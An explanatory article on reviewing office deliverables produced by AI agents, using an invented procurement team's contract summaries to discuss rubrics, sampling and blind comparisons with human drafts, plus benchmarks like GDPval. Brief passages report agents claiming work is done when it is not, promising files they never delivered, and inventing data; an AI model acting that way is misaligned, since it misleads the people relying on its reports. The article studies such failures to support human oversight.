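# Quality Assurance for Knowledge Work Delegated to AI Agents

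## How delegated work is assigned, reviewed and reused

Quality assurance for delegated knowledge work is the set of practices a team uses to decide whether it can use what an AI agent has produced. The agent's work is ordinary office work, such as reports, financial analyses, contract summaries and spreadsheets. A person describes the assignment, and the agent, which is software built around a language model, carries it out and returns a finished file. Someone then has to use the file, fix it or throw it away. Many teams also turn what they learned from one assignment into written instructions for the next, so a reviewer's decision about a single document can affect hundreds of later ones.

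### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model takes in text and produces text. To work on files, it needs other software, called the **harness**, to supply the documents, run the searches and calculations the model proposes, and pass back the results. The model and the harness together make up the **agent**. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines an agent this way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise writes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing both parts at once.

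OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a worked example for developers, defines the harness more broadly, also including the instructions, output requirements and validation checks. Under this definition, a team that edits the instructions has changed its agent, even if the model stays the same.

During a run, the model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The **trace** is the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls (requests that the harness run some program) and intermediate results. Anthropic uses the example of a flight-booking agent to distinguish the trace from the outcome. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An agent's closing message is therefore poor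 evidence that the work is done and needs to be checked.

### How delegating differs from asking a chatbot

**Delegated work** is a task that a person hands to an agent to complete with little or no checking between steps. Someone who uses a chatbot for a contract asks about one clause and reads the answer before asking about the next, whereas someone who delegates the work sees the **deliverable**, meaning the finished memo, spreadsheet or edited document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes delegation as knowledge workers supervising models that complete tasks for them, and notes that these workers may lack the time or expertise to review the changes.

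Delegation to AI is a matter of degree. Xu and colleagues count even a question-answering system as an agent if somebody delegates the answering to it and checks the answers. Quality depends on how much the system does before a person first looks at its work. In financial research, the subject of *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), the user delegates both gathering and analyzing information, and receives a judgment without seeing any of the steps in between.

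Many products now display the agent's trace, but *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' accounts of failures in delegated tasks, argues that this visibility does not ensure effective oversight. It recommends that interfaces group actions by goal instead of listing them in order of time. An agent may also find the right passage in a document and then produce a judgment that the passage did not affect, which is the main subject of *Reading Is Not Using*. Even a patient reader of the trace could miss this failure, because the trace would show the agent opening the correct file.

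*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that delegation frees people for higher-level tasks and lets them complete more work, but also leads them to disengage from the output. It recommends verifying selectively, which is sensible but works only if people have some idea where the errors are likely to be.

### An invented team and its figures

The worked examples use an invented procurement team, and all its figures are illustrative. Each month the team needs 200 one-page summaries of supplier contracts, so that buyers can see renewal dates, notice periods and liability limits without reading the contracts. A person takes 180 minutes to read a contract and write its summary. An AI agent produces a summary in 5 minutes, and a person then takes 30 minutes to review it.

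| Illustrative figures | One summary | 200 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person writes it | 180 minutes | 600 hours |
| The agent produces it | 5 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| A person reviews it | 30 minutes | 100 hours |

Staff time falls from 600 hours a month to 100 if the agent's work needs only review. The table leaves out the time spent correcting summaries, rewriting some from scratch and maintaining instructions, as well as the effects of unnoticed errors. It also shows that the pressure to save time will fall on review, because halving review would save staff 50 hours a month. A faster agent would save them nothing, since the 5 minutes in the table are the agent's time.

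### One pass through the cycle

Take one of the 200 contracts, which renews automatically on 31 December unless the team gives notice.

A team member assigns the work by writing a brief. According to Xu and colleagues, a complete brief specifies the objective, the constraints, the available resources, the permissions, and the conditions under which the task counts as done. Those completion conditions are easy to leave vague. An **acceptance standard** is the written list of conditions that a deliverable must meet before the team uses it, and a **rubric** breaks that standard into separately scored criteria, such as "states the notice period currently in force". Without a standard and rubric, two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same page and have no agreed measure for deciding between them.

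The agent opens the main agreement, finds a notice period of 90 days in clause 14, and calculates that the team must give notice by 2 October. It does not open a later amendment in the same folder, signed by both parties, which lengthened the period to 180 days. The true deadline is 4 July. Missing one file has made two entries wrong, the notice period and the deadline. This is a small example of what Anthropic describes as mistakes that propagate and compound over many steps. In a long assignment, the team has to consider whether to place a check partway through, before later steps build on an early mistake.

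A reviewer receives the summary. She may be able to compare it with a **human draft**, a version of the same deliverable that a person wrote without the agent. A script may have confirmed that every required field contains an entry, and a **model grader**, a language model that scores or compares deliverables, may have given the summary a high mark. These aids can help her, but they can also reassure her too much, especially if the last forty summaries were fine. **Over-reliance** means accepting an agent's output when adequate checking would have led to its rejection or correction. This time she looks through the folder and finds the amendment.

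**Acceptance or correction.** She corrects the notice period and the deadline and approves the page. It is now an **accepted output**, a deliverable that a reviewer has approved with or without corrections. If she missed another mistake, it reaches the buyers as an **escaped defect**, a defect that review failed to catch.

**The instruction.** Other contracts have amendments too, so correcting one page doesn't fix the underlying fault. Agent Skills, a website that documents a widely used format for agent instructions, recommends starting from this kind of episode. It advises completing a real task with the agent, noting which steps worked and which corrections a person had to make, and extracting the reusable pattern. It also advises running the new instruction on real tasks and reading the traces as well as the results. The risk is drawing the wrong lesson. The instruction "Use the most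 recent document in the folder" would have prevented the error in this summary, but it would cause one in the next summary if the most recent document there is an unsigned draft.

**The next run.** The instruction now applies to next month's contracts, including kinds the agent already handled well. A **regression** is a task that the agent completed before the team added or changed an instruction but fails afterwards. To find regressions before the buyers do, a team needs **held-out tasks**, which are contracts it reserves for testing and never uses when writing the instructions. Many rounds of editing can also produce **drift**, a gradual movement of instructions or outputs away from the standard, even when each edit looks harmless.

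OpenAI has published a runnable version of this cycle. An agent reads two dozen files about a fictional company that an investor might buy, then writes a memo, a risk register and a table of evidence. The program records five runs, collects comments on them from a person and a model, converts the comments into repeatable tests, and produces a ranked list of changes to the harness. The developer decides how much of this happens without a person, and OpenAI says a common starting point is for a developer to approve each change. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it isn't evidence that the cycle improves real work, because it runs on synthetic data and includes no comparison with a team that works another way.

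### What a skill contains

Such instructions are usually kept in a **skill**, a written instruction file, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Skills are common in programming but can be used for other work. O'Reilly mentions a legal team's checklist for document review and a support team's rules for when a human takes over.

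Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder with one text file, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in any form. The procurement team's first skill could be six lines long.

```
---
name: supplier-contract-summary
description: Summarises supplier contracts on one page. Use when asked to summarise a supplier agreement.
---
1. Look for signed amendments first. Where one changes a clause, report the amended clause.
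2. Give the notice period, renewal date and liability cap with clause numbers. If one is missing, write "not found".
```

The two rows of dashes mark off the header. The name can have up to 64 characters and the description up to 1,024. When a session starts, the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). It loads the numbered instructions only if the task appears to match the description, so an agent working on a press release does not load the contract rules. Agent Skills recommends keeping the instructions below 5,000 tokens. The same folder can also hold templates, reference documents and scripts for the agent to open when it needs them. If the description is vague ("Helps with contracts"), the agent may not open the skill for the task the team wrote it for.

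Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* that a skill is versioned text that doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), so people can inspect its influence and reverse it. If the first numbered line turns out to do harm, the team can delete it without retraining the model. Deleting the line does not repair the summaries that the agent wrote while it was there, though, and the team will want to know which ones those were. Results so far on whether a given skill helps at all are uneven.

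### Silent defects, and why accepted does not mean correct

The reviewer in the example found the amendment, but it would have been easy to miss because nothing in the summary looked wrong. The summary had a notice period in the right place and cited a clause that does say 90 days. A **silent defect** is an error that triggers no warning and leaves the deliverable looking finished. With a visible failure, such as a file that will not open or an empty liability cap field, the reviewer at least knows to look for a problem.

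In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this contrast in an experiment with a coding agent. In one condition, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In another, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement, so participants could find the fault only by inspecting the code, thinking through the requirements or writing their own tests. Participants often missed these silent faults while feeling confident in the result.

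Errors like these can easily occur in office documents, which often have no automatic checks. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter become 800. In OpenAI's fictional company, the board's slides list annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, but the finance department's controlled figure is $36.9 million. An agent that copied the number from the slides would produce a tidy memo with a real citation but the wrong revenue.

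An approval records that a reviewer was satisfied with a summary, but the summary is correct only if it matches the contract. When a reviewer rejects a sound summary, the team does up to 180 minutes of needless rewriting that shows up in the timesheets, but approving a faulty one leaves no such record. Suppose the team approves 190 of its 200 summaries, and 10 of those 190 contain an error nobody saw. Its records will show 190 good summaries when at most 180 of them are good, and the team cannot discover the difference by counting approvals.

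Approvals may nevertheless be the only signal a team has. Kang and colleagues note that teams may lack reliable information about whether a run in production succeeded, partly because privacy and compliance rules prevent companies from inspecting or grading users' traces at scale. Such a team will be tempted to treat approved outputs as correct when it chooses which ones to learn from. If the reviewer had approved the 90-day summary, a colleague could have used it as a model and written the instruction "Take the notice period from the termination clause of the main agreement." The agent would then follow that instruction on every contract with an amendment, and a reviewer who checked the summaries against the team's instructions would find that they complied.

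## Setting the acceptance standard and the depth of review

The procurement team can write most of its acceptance standard before the agent produces any summaries, because the standard depends on how buyers use them. A buyer who relies on a wrong notice deadline may have to pay for another year of an unwanted contract, while a buyer who finds a clumsy sentence only has to reread it. If the team combines both faults into one score, good prose can offset a wrong date.

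### Conditions that must never fail

Suppose the team scores each summary on eight equally weighted items. The 90-day summary from the earlier example has the wrong notice period and deadline but is correct on the other six items, so it scores 75%, which looks like a pass.

Rubrics written by experts can have the same weakness. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. A response that failed one core requirement and met all the others could keep as much as 95% of the score, averaged across the rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be ranked, the weights gave more credit to less essential requirements. The judgments of what was essential came from a language model playing five experts, so these figures need confirming with real practitioners.

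The usual remedy is a gate, a condition that can fail a deliverable by itself. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) applies one to 223 professional tasks. An answer scores zero if it fails any mandatory item. If it passes them all, it gets 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for thoroughness and up to 0.25 for signs of an experienced practitioner. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the other items, so the unusable answers contained a good deal of competent work.

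Maloo wrote the mandatory items by predicting how an answer would go wrong. One task is to write a performance improvement plan for an engineer who once sued an employer. A conventional plan would include goals that depend on colleagues, such as taking part in code reviews, and he could later argue that they had refused to cooperate. A mandatory item therefore requires goals he can meet alone. The procurement team can likewise start from the harm and look for mistakes in a tidy summary that would cause it, such as overlooking an amendment or treating an unsigned draft as binding.

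*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also has gates but is more lenient, because a run that fails a must-pass criterion can keep a reduced score, for example at most 0.60. The benchmark is meant to compare agents, and a plain pass or fail would barely separate four of the models, since only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs earned full credit. A buyer needs to know whether to use a page, and a score of 0.60 doesn't settle that. The team can record a pass or fail for each summary, along with a graded score to track quality from month to month.

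### A rubric for the contract summaries

Someone who didn't write the rubric has to be able to apply it. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, requires each item to test exactly one thing and to contain everything needed to score it. An item such as "the dates and notice terms are correct" tests two things, so two reviewers could score a page with one wrong date differently.

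The other rule is harder to apply to office work. A benchmark can put the answer into the item ("states a notice period of 180 days") because an expert has already worked it out. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, this took three legal experts per question, at $44.10 to $73.50 each. The procurement team would have to read all 200 contracts to write such items, and would then have little need for the agent. So its items have to specify where the reviewer can find the answer.

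| | Item | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Must pass** | 1. The renewal or end date matches the signed text in force. | Read the term clause and every signed amendment. |
| | 2. The notice period matches the signed text in force. | Read the notice clause and every signed amendment. |
| | 3. The last day for giving notice equals the renewal date minus the notice period. | Recalculate it. |
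| | 4. The liability cap matches the signed text in force, or reads "not found" if there is none. | Search every signed document for limits on liability. |
| | 5. Any conflict between signed documents appears under "Needs review". | Compare the signed documents. |
| **Graded, 0 to 2 points** | 6. Each entry taken from a contract cites its document and clause. | 2 if all do, 1 if one does not, 0 otherwise. |
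| | 7. The notice deadline is easy to find. | 2 if it is in the first three lines, 1 if lower on the page, 0 if only inside a paragraph. |
| | 8. The page explains legal terms that buyers do not use. | 2 if it explains all of them, 1 if it misses one, 0 otherwise. |

A summary passes if it meets all five must-pass items and earns at least 4 of the 6 graded points. The 90-day summary would fail even with all 6 points because it misses at least one must-pass item.

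Item 5 gives the agent an alternative to guessing. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a contract-review task that requires the report to include a similar list of clauses too ambiguous to rule on. Only the graded items cover matters of taste, and work that scores zero on any one of them can still earn enough points to pass. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, likewise limits unavoidable subjective preferences to optional items.

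Eight items is a moderate length for the list. *LifeSearch* averages 19.8 items per task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers banking, consulting and law, averages 4.06 because it scores only what a task needs to count as complete. A longer list would take more of the reviewer's 30 minutes.

Reading a rubric is a weak way to test it. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in sound rubrics and asked a model to name them. The model was right in 57% of cases, and it recognized only 18% of the untouched rubrics as healthy. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, argue that applying a rubric to several different attempts makes its faults visible. In their example, the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes the same numbers as fixed values. Both pass every item on the rubric, but only the formulas will update when a figure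 changes.

On 259 spreadsheet tasks, the method's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, while rubrics that the same model wrote from only the request and the original file passed 42.6%. The method had a somewhat unfair advantage, since it also had access to the changes in the correct workbook.

*FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, recommends testing a new rubric by having two evaluators independently score deliverables known to differ in quality. The procurement team could do this in an afternoon, using a careful human draft, the 90-day summary and a few pages with planted errors. If the two colleagues scoring them disagree about item 8, they should reword or drop it.

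A model can write the first draft of the rubric. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of code changes, developers revised 44 of 50 model-drafted rubrics but never had to start from scratch.

### Criteria drift

Even a tested rubric will probably change once reviewers start using it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) uses the term **criteria drift** for the way people revise their criteria as they grade. In the study, nine practitioners set up automatic checks for a small task in which a model picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing what the model returned, they wanted to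 require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

That study used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long out of date, and gave each participant at most 40 minutes. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) later watched 12 people with experience of model-based scoring work on patient triage, essays, product relevance and résumés. They too discovered their criteria gradually while looking at outputs, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Shankar worked on both studies, so the later one is not fully independent, and neither study shows whether the revised criteria were better than the originals.

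A revision is clearly better when it reflects something the reviewer has learned about contracts, such as a new item about amendments added after finding one. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model seldom manages "all" is more doubtful, since this may just lower the standard to match the agent's work. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a similar problem when some of their automatic repairs made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. A sensible rule for the procurement team is to let any reviewer propose a stricter item, but to relax a must-pass item only when a buyer confirms that the looser version is safe to use.

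The team can finish much of the early revision by grading some summaries before it finalizes version 1. One participant in the 2024 study thought everyone should look at 20 examples first.

### Versions and regrading

After that, each change to the rubric gets a new version number, a date and a reason. Each verdict should record the rubric version, the version of the summary and the documents the reviewer consulted. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, a test of agents on long professional projects, reuse an earlier verdict only if the deliverable, the requirement and the evidence are all unchanged. An office can apply the same rule:

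- If the team adds or tightens a must-pass item, it regrades accepted summaries that buyers still use, on that item only. Suppose it adds item 5 when 400 summaries are in use and 70 of those contracts have more than one signed document. Reviewers need to make 70 short checks.
- If a supplier signs an amendment, the team regrades that supplier's summary, even though nobody has touched the rubric.
- If the team rewords an item for clarity, it regrades a small fixed set of old summaries. If no verdict changes, the other verdicts can stand.
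- If only the graded items change, old summaries can keep their scores, but the team should not compare average scores across the two versions.

Summaries that somebody used as models for the agent's instructions should come first in any regrading.

The fixed set can also help show whether average scores fell because the agent's work got worse or because the grader became stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly rescoring items whose content and human labels never change, so any change in their scores must come from the grader. This matters especially for model graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of five such shifts.

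People also change their minds when the rules stay the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One repeated the original label on 61 items and the other on 67. These were judgments such as whether a phrase was annoying. Judgments about dates should be more consistent, but those for item 8 could easily vary this much.

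### Choosing how much to review

The depth of review depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how easily a reviewer can find it. In the running example, the team can correct the notice period at no cost until 4 July. After that, correcting it won't stop the contract from renewing. A buyer who trusts the wrong deadline of 2 October also has no reason to look at the contract before July.

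If, for example, reviewing a summary costs $30 in staff time and one summary in 50 has a serious error, reviewing every summary costs $1,500 for each serious error it could catch. Full review is then worth the money if such an error costs more than roughly $1,500 on average. That threshold rises if reviewers miss some of the errors.

| Depth | What it can catch | What gets through | Where it fits |
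| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | Any error that a reviewer can recognize | Errors that the reviewer overlooks | Large commitments, automatic renewals, contracts with amendments |
| Random sample | Faults that affect many summaries | Rare faults, and any fault on a page outside the sample | Small contracts that the team can end at any time |
| Automated checks only | Empty fields, wrong arithmetic, quotations missing from the source | A misread clause or an unopened document | Low-stakes lists where a user would notice and fix an error |

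A team can combine these depths within one summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. A script can recalculate item 3 for all 200 summaries in seconds, but the 90-day summary would pass that check because 2 October is 90 days before 31 December. Items 1, 2, 4 and 5 require somebody to find the right documents, and the team still has to choose between full review and sampling for those items.

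The team also has to decide who is responsible for the result. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where work can proceed despite a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what happens next. If summaries reach the buyers' folder automatically and the reviewer comments a day later, the reviewer cannot fairly be held responsible for what buyers read in the meantime. Before considering sampling, teams in licensed professions such as law and auditing should check their profession's rules on who must supervise and sign the work.

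### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer draws 60 summaries at random, checks them fully and finds no serious error. It would be natural to conclude that the error rate is close to zero, but 60 summaries are too few for that. If a fraction *p* of the agent's summaries contain a serious error, the chance that one randomly chosen summary is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 60 in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^60. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

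*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

If the true rate of serious errors were higher than 4.9%, a clean sample of 60 would occur less than one time in 20. A rate of 4% would be consistent with that result, and at that rate a month's 200 summaries would contain eight serious errors on average.

| Random summaries checked, none with a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
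| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean items gives nearly the same limits and is easier to remember. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team needs 299 clean summaries, about a month and a half of its output. If the sample of 60 contains one serious error instead of none, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

These limits apply to the agent's work in general, as long as the contracts and the agent stay much the same. For one batch of 200, the team can set a slightly tighter limit because it knows that the 60 summaries it checked are clean. The other 140 could still contain eight serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that the batch has no more than two, a reviewer would have to check 126 of the 200 and find no serious errors.

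The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every serious error. A reviewer who catches only 80% of them could find nothing in 60 summaries when the true rate was as high as 6.1%. The 60 must also be chosen at random, because the first 60 to arrive might all come from one supplier with a simple standard contract.

A purely random draw can waste effort when errors cluster. Jarmak illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would typically contain only two defective items, too few to show how well a reviewer detects them. Sampling separately from each group helps, but the results must then be weighted by group size. Suppose 40 of the team's 200 contracts have amendments, and a reviewer checks 30 summaries from that group and 30 from the rest. The reviewer finds three errors in the first group and none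 in the second. That is 5% of the sample, but the estimate for the whole batch is 2%, because only a fifth of the contracts have amendments. Since the estimated error rate among the 40 amended contracts is 10%, the team should probably review all of them.

### When sampling is not enough

Suppose one of the 200 summaries covers a contract worth $2 million a year. If the team samples 60 at random, there is a 70% chance that nobody checks this one. A clean sample would suggest that the batch is sound, but the notice deadline in this summary would remain unverified. Collecting 299 clean summaries first would not change this, since a 1% error rate still means two serious errors in an average month, and either could be in the summary of the $2 million contract. The error rate may also be higher for large contracts if suppliers negotiate more amendments to them.

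The team therefore has to identify its high-stakes contracts before it draws any sample, and have a person check every must-pass item on each one. It can identify them from the contract values and renewal terms in its purchasing records. The agent's summaries are a poor basis for this, because if the agent wrongly wrote "no automatic renewal," the team would class the contract as low-risk.

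## Comparing agent outputs with human drafts

Checking summaries against the contracts shows the procurement team how often the agent is wrong, but not whether the team would do better by writing the summaries itself, since people overlook amendments too. To find out, the team needs human drafts of some of the same summaries and a fair way to compare them with the agent's. A common method is the **blind pairwise comparison**, in which a grader reads two unlabelled versions of the same deliverable and picks the better one or calls a tie.

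### Running the comparison

Suppose the team picks 40 of its 200 contracts at random. For each one, an employee and the agent get the same brief and the same documents. If only the employee had the amendments, the agent would produce a worse draft for a reason unrelated to how well it reads contracts.

The employee writes her draft without seeing the agent's version. If she started from the agent's page, she could copy its 90-day notice period, and the grader would see two pages that agree. The agent must not see her draft either, so she saves it outside the folder.

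A colleague who won't be grading removes names, file properties and remarks such as "Let me know if you would like any changes" from the agent's output and the human draft, and puts both into the same template. Otherwise, a grader could mark the agent's version down out of distrust of AI, or up out of enthusiasm for it. A shared template suits a one-page summary, but a slide deck should keep its original layout because the layout is part of the work.

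The colleague also tosses a coin for each pair to decide which version comes first. Some graders may favour whichever version they read first, and a fixed order would give the same side that advantage in all 40 pairs. A fixed order would also let anyone who recognized one of the agent's pages identify all the others.

Graders should have the same job as the people who wrote the drafts. An outsider can judge the prose but may not notice when a summary mistakes the contract's end date for the deadline for giving notice. Nobody should grade a pair that includes their own draft, since they would recognize it. Each grader has the full contract folder and records which version is better, or a tie, along with the reasons, before learning which one the agent wrote. If the agent lost because it missed an amendment, the team should change the agent's instructions, but if its version was only slightly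 wordy, the team may decide to do nothing.

After grading, the team can ask the graders to guess which versions came from the agent. Random guessing would get about 20 out of 40 right, and would get 30 or more right only about once in a thousand trials. If the graders score that high, they could probably tell the versions apart, and their opinions about AI may have affected their verdicts.

### GDPval's design and first results

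*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used this method to compare AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. These include lawyers, accountants and nurses, as well as buyers and purchasing agents, whose work is close to the procurement team's.

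The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220, five per occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts reviewed each task five times on average. The median task takes a professional 4 hours. The mean is about 7 hours because some tasks are very long, with the longest taking 605 hours. The 2026 *GDPval* slides by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, prepared for the machine-learning conference ICLR, include a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of booking steps and a file of screenshots into a printable procedure for colleagues.

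For the 220 public tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared each model's deliverable with a human professional's. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, but the paper still recommends human experts.

When OpenAI launched the benchmark in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their results worsened steadily as the tasks got longer.

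The graders often disagreed. Their agreement score was 71%, on a scale that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Picking winners at random would score 50%. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review some of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. So a verdict on one pair is weak evidence, and the procurement team shouldn't rewrite its instructions because of a single loss.

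The written reasons are more informative than the totals. The most common reason Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost was that they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The paper doesn't show how much these clues affected the verdicts.

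### Scores since the launch

The best GDPval score rose quickly. The ICLR *GDPval* slides put the top model at roughly 74% wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 83.0% for GPT‑5.4, up from 70.9% for GPT‑5.2. The best score reached 84.9% in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

These figures are comparable only if OpenAI kept its grading the same. The 2025 paper describes its graders in detail, but the GPT-5.5 announcement doesn't identify its graders, and OpenAI was testing its own product against its competitors'. The 220 public tasks have also been available since 2025, so developers could have used them to improve later models. A few points of grading error couldn't explain the rise from 47.6%, but the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is small enough that a team choosing between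 them should ignore it.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a successor for internal use that covers long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model launched on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Because the two versions of GDPval use different tasks, this gain cannot be added to the 84.9%.

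Other organizations run versions of GDPval with a language model as the grader. The best known is probably Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which uses the 220 public tasks. It reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In an archived copy from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 has 1890 points and GPT-5.5 has 1769. The 121-point gap means the grader should rate the Claude deliverable higher in about two out of three comparisons. The ratings help a team choose between the two models, but they don't estimate how often either one matches a professional, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 84.9%.

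### Why other studies give much lower scores

AI matched professionals 84.9% of the time in one test, but agents have done much worse in others. In October 2025, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects from freelancers' paid work in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's deliverable in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved since then, so that figure is out of date. But it was published only a month after GDPval's 47.6%, so progress in AI can't explain much of the difference between the two.

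Newer tests also show low scores. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026, with assignments in eleven fields and a default limit of eight hours for each. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12% and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance assignment, the model has to find the facts about a private equity deal in about 2,000 files.

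Much of the difference probably comes from the brief. SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval puts everything the model needs into the prompt, whereas gathering context is a large part of real work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested its effect by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The procurement team would be making a similar change if it stopped giving the agent a folder with one contract and its two amendments, and instead asked it to find the amendments in a shared drive.

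The pass mark also matters. A deliverable in GDPval succeeds if a grader thinks it is at least as good as one particular professional's work, even if both have faults. A client can reject a whole project because of one missing file. Longer projects have more chances for such a mistake, and Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers much longer than a typical GDPval task takes a professional.

Results also depend on how well the judge knows the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that someone who has spent months on a question will find faults that a grader with an hour or two might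 miss. In the procurement example, the buyers who have negotiated with the supplier have that kind of knowledge, so the team should have them grade at least some of the pairs.

A model's scores can differ widely between tests of knowledge work, even when the same company reports them. In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval, 60.0% on FinanceAgent and 54.1% on OfficeQA Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 67.3% on GDPval and 18.1% on OfficeQA Pro.

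The team can't predict from any of these numbers how the agent will do on supplier contracts. GDPval is probably the closest match, because the team's assignment is short and has a precise brief and a known set of documents. But only five of GDPval's public tasks come from buyers and purchasing agents, so the team still has to run its own trial.

### What can go wrong with the comparison

**The human draft may be wrong.** If the employee also misses the amendment, both summaries will wrongly give a notice period of 90 days. The grader may well declare a tie, which will count as a success for the agent. A grader may also mark down the agent's correct answer of 180 days because the other summary has a more familiar style, and the grader assumes a colleague wrote it and trusts it. Graders therefore have to check disputed facts against the contract, and somebody has to check the facts on which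 both summaries agree.

The result also depends on who writes the human drafts. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the experts who applied to write tasks for GDPval, so the professionals it chose may be better than the average employee. If the procurement team asks its best contract manager to write all 40 drafts with no deadline, the agent will look worse than it would compared with the summaries buyers normally get. The team should ask the people who usually do the job and give them the usual 180 minutes.

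**Polish can outweigh accuracy.** In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. This doesn't prove that graders preferred appearance to accuracy, because the researchers ran Claude through its own app, and the two models had different tools.

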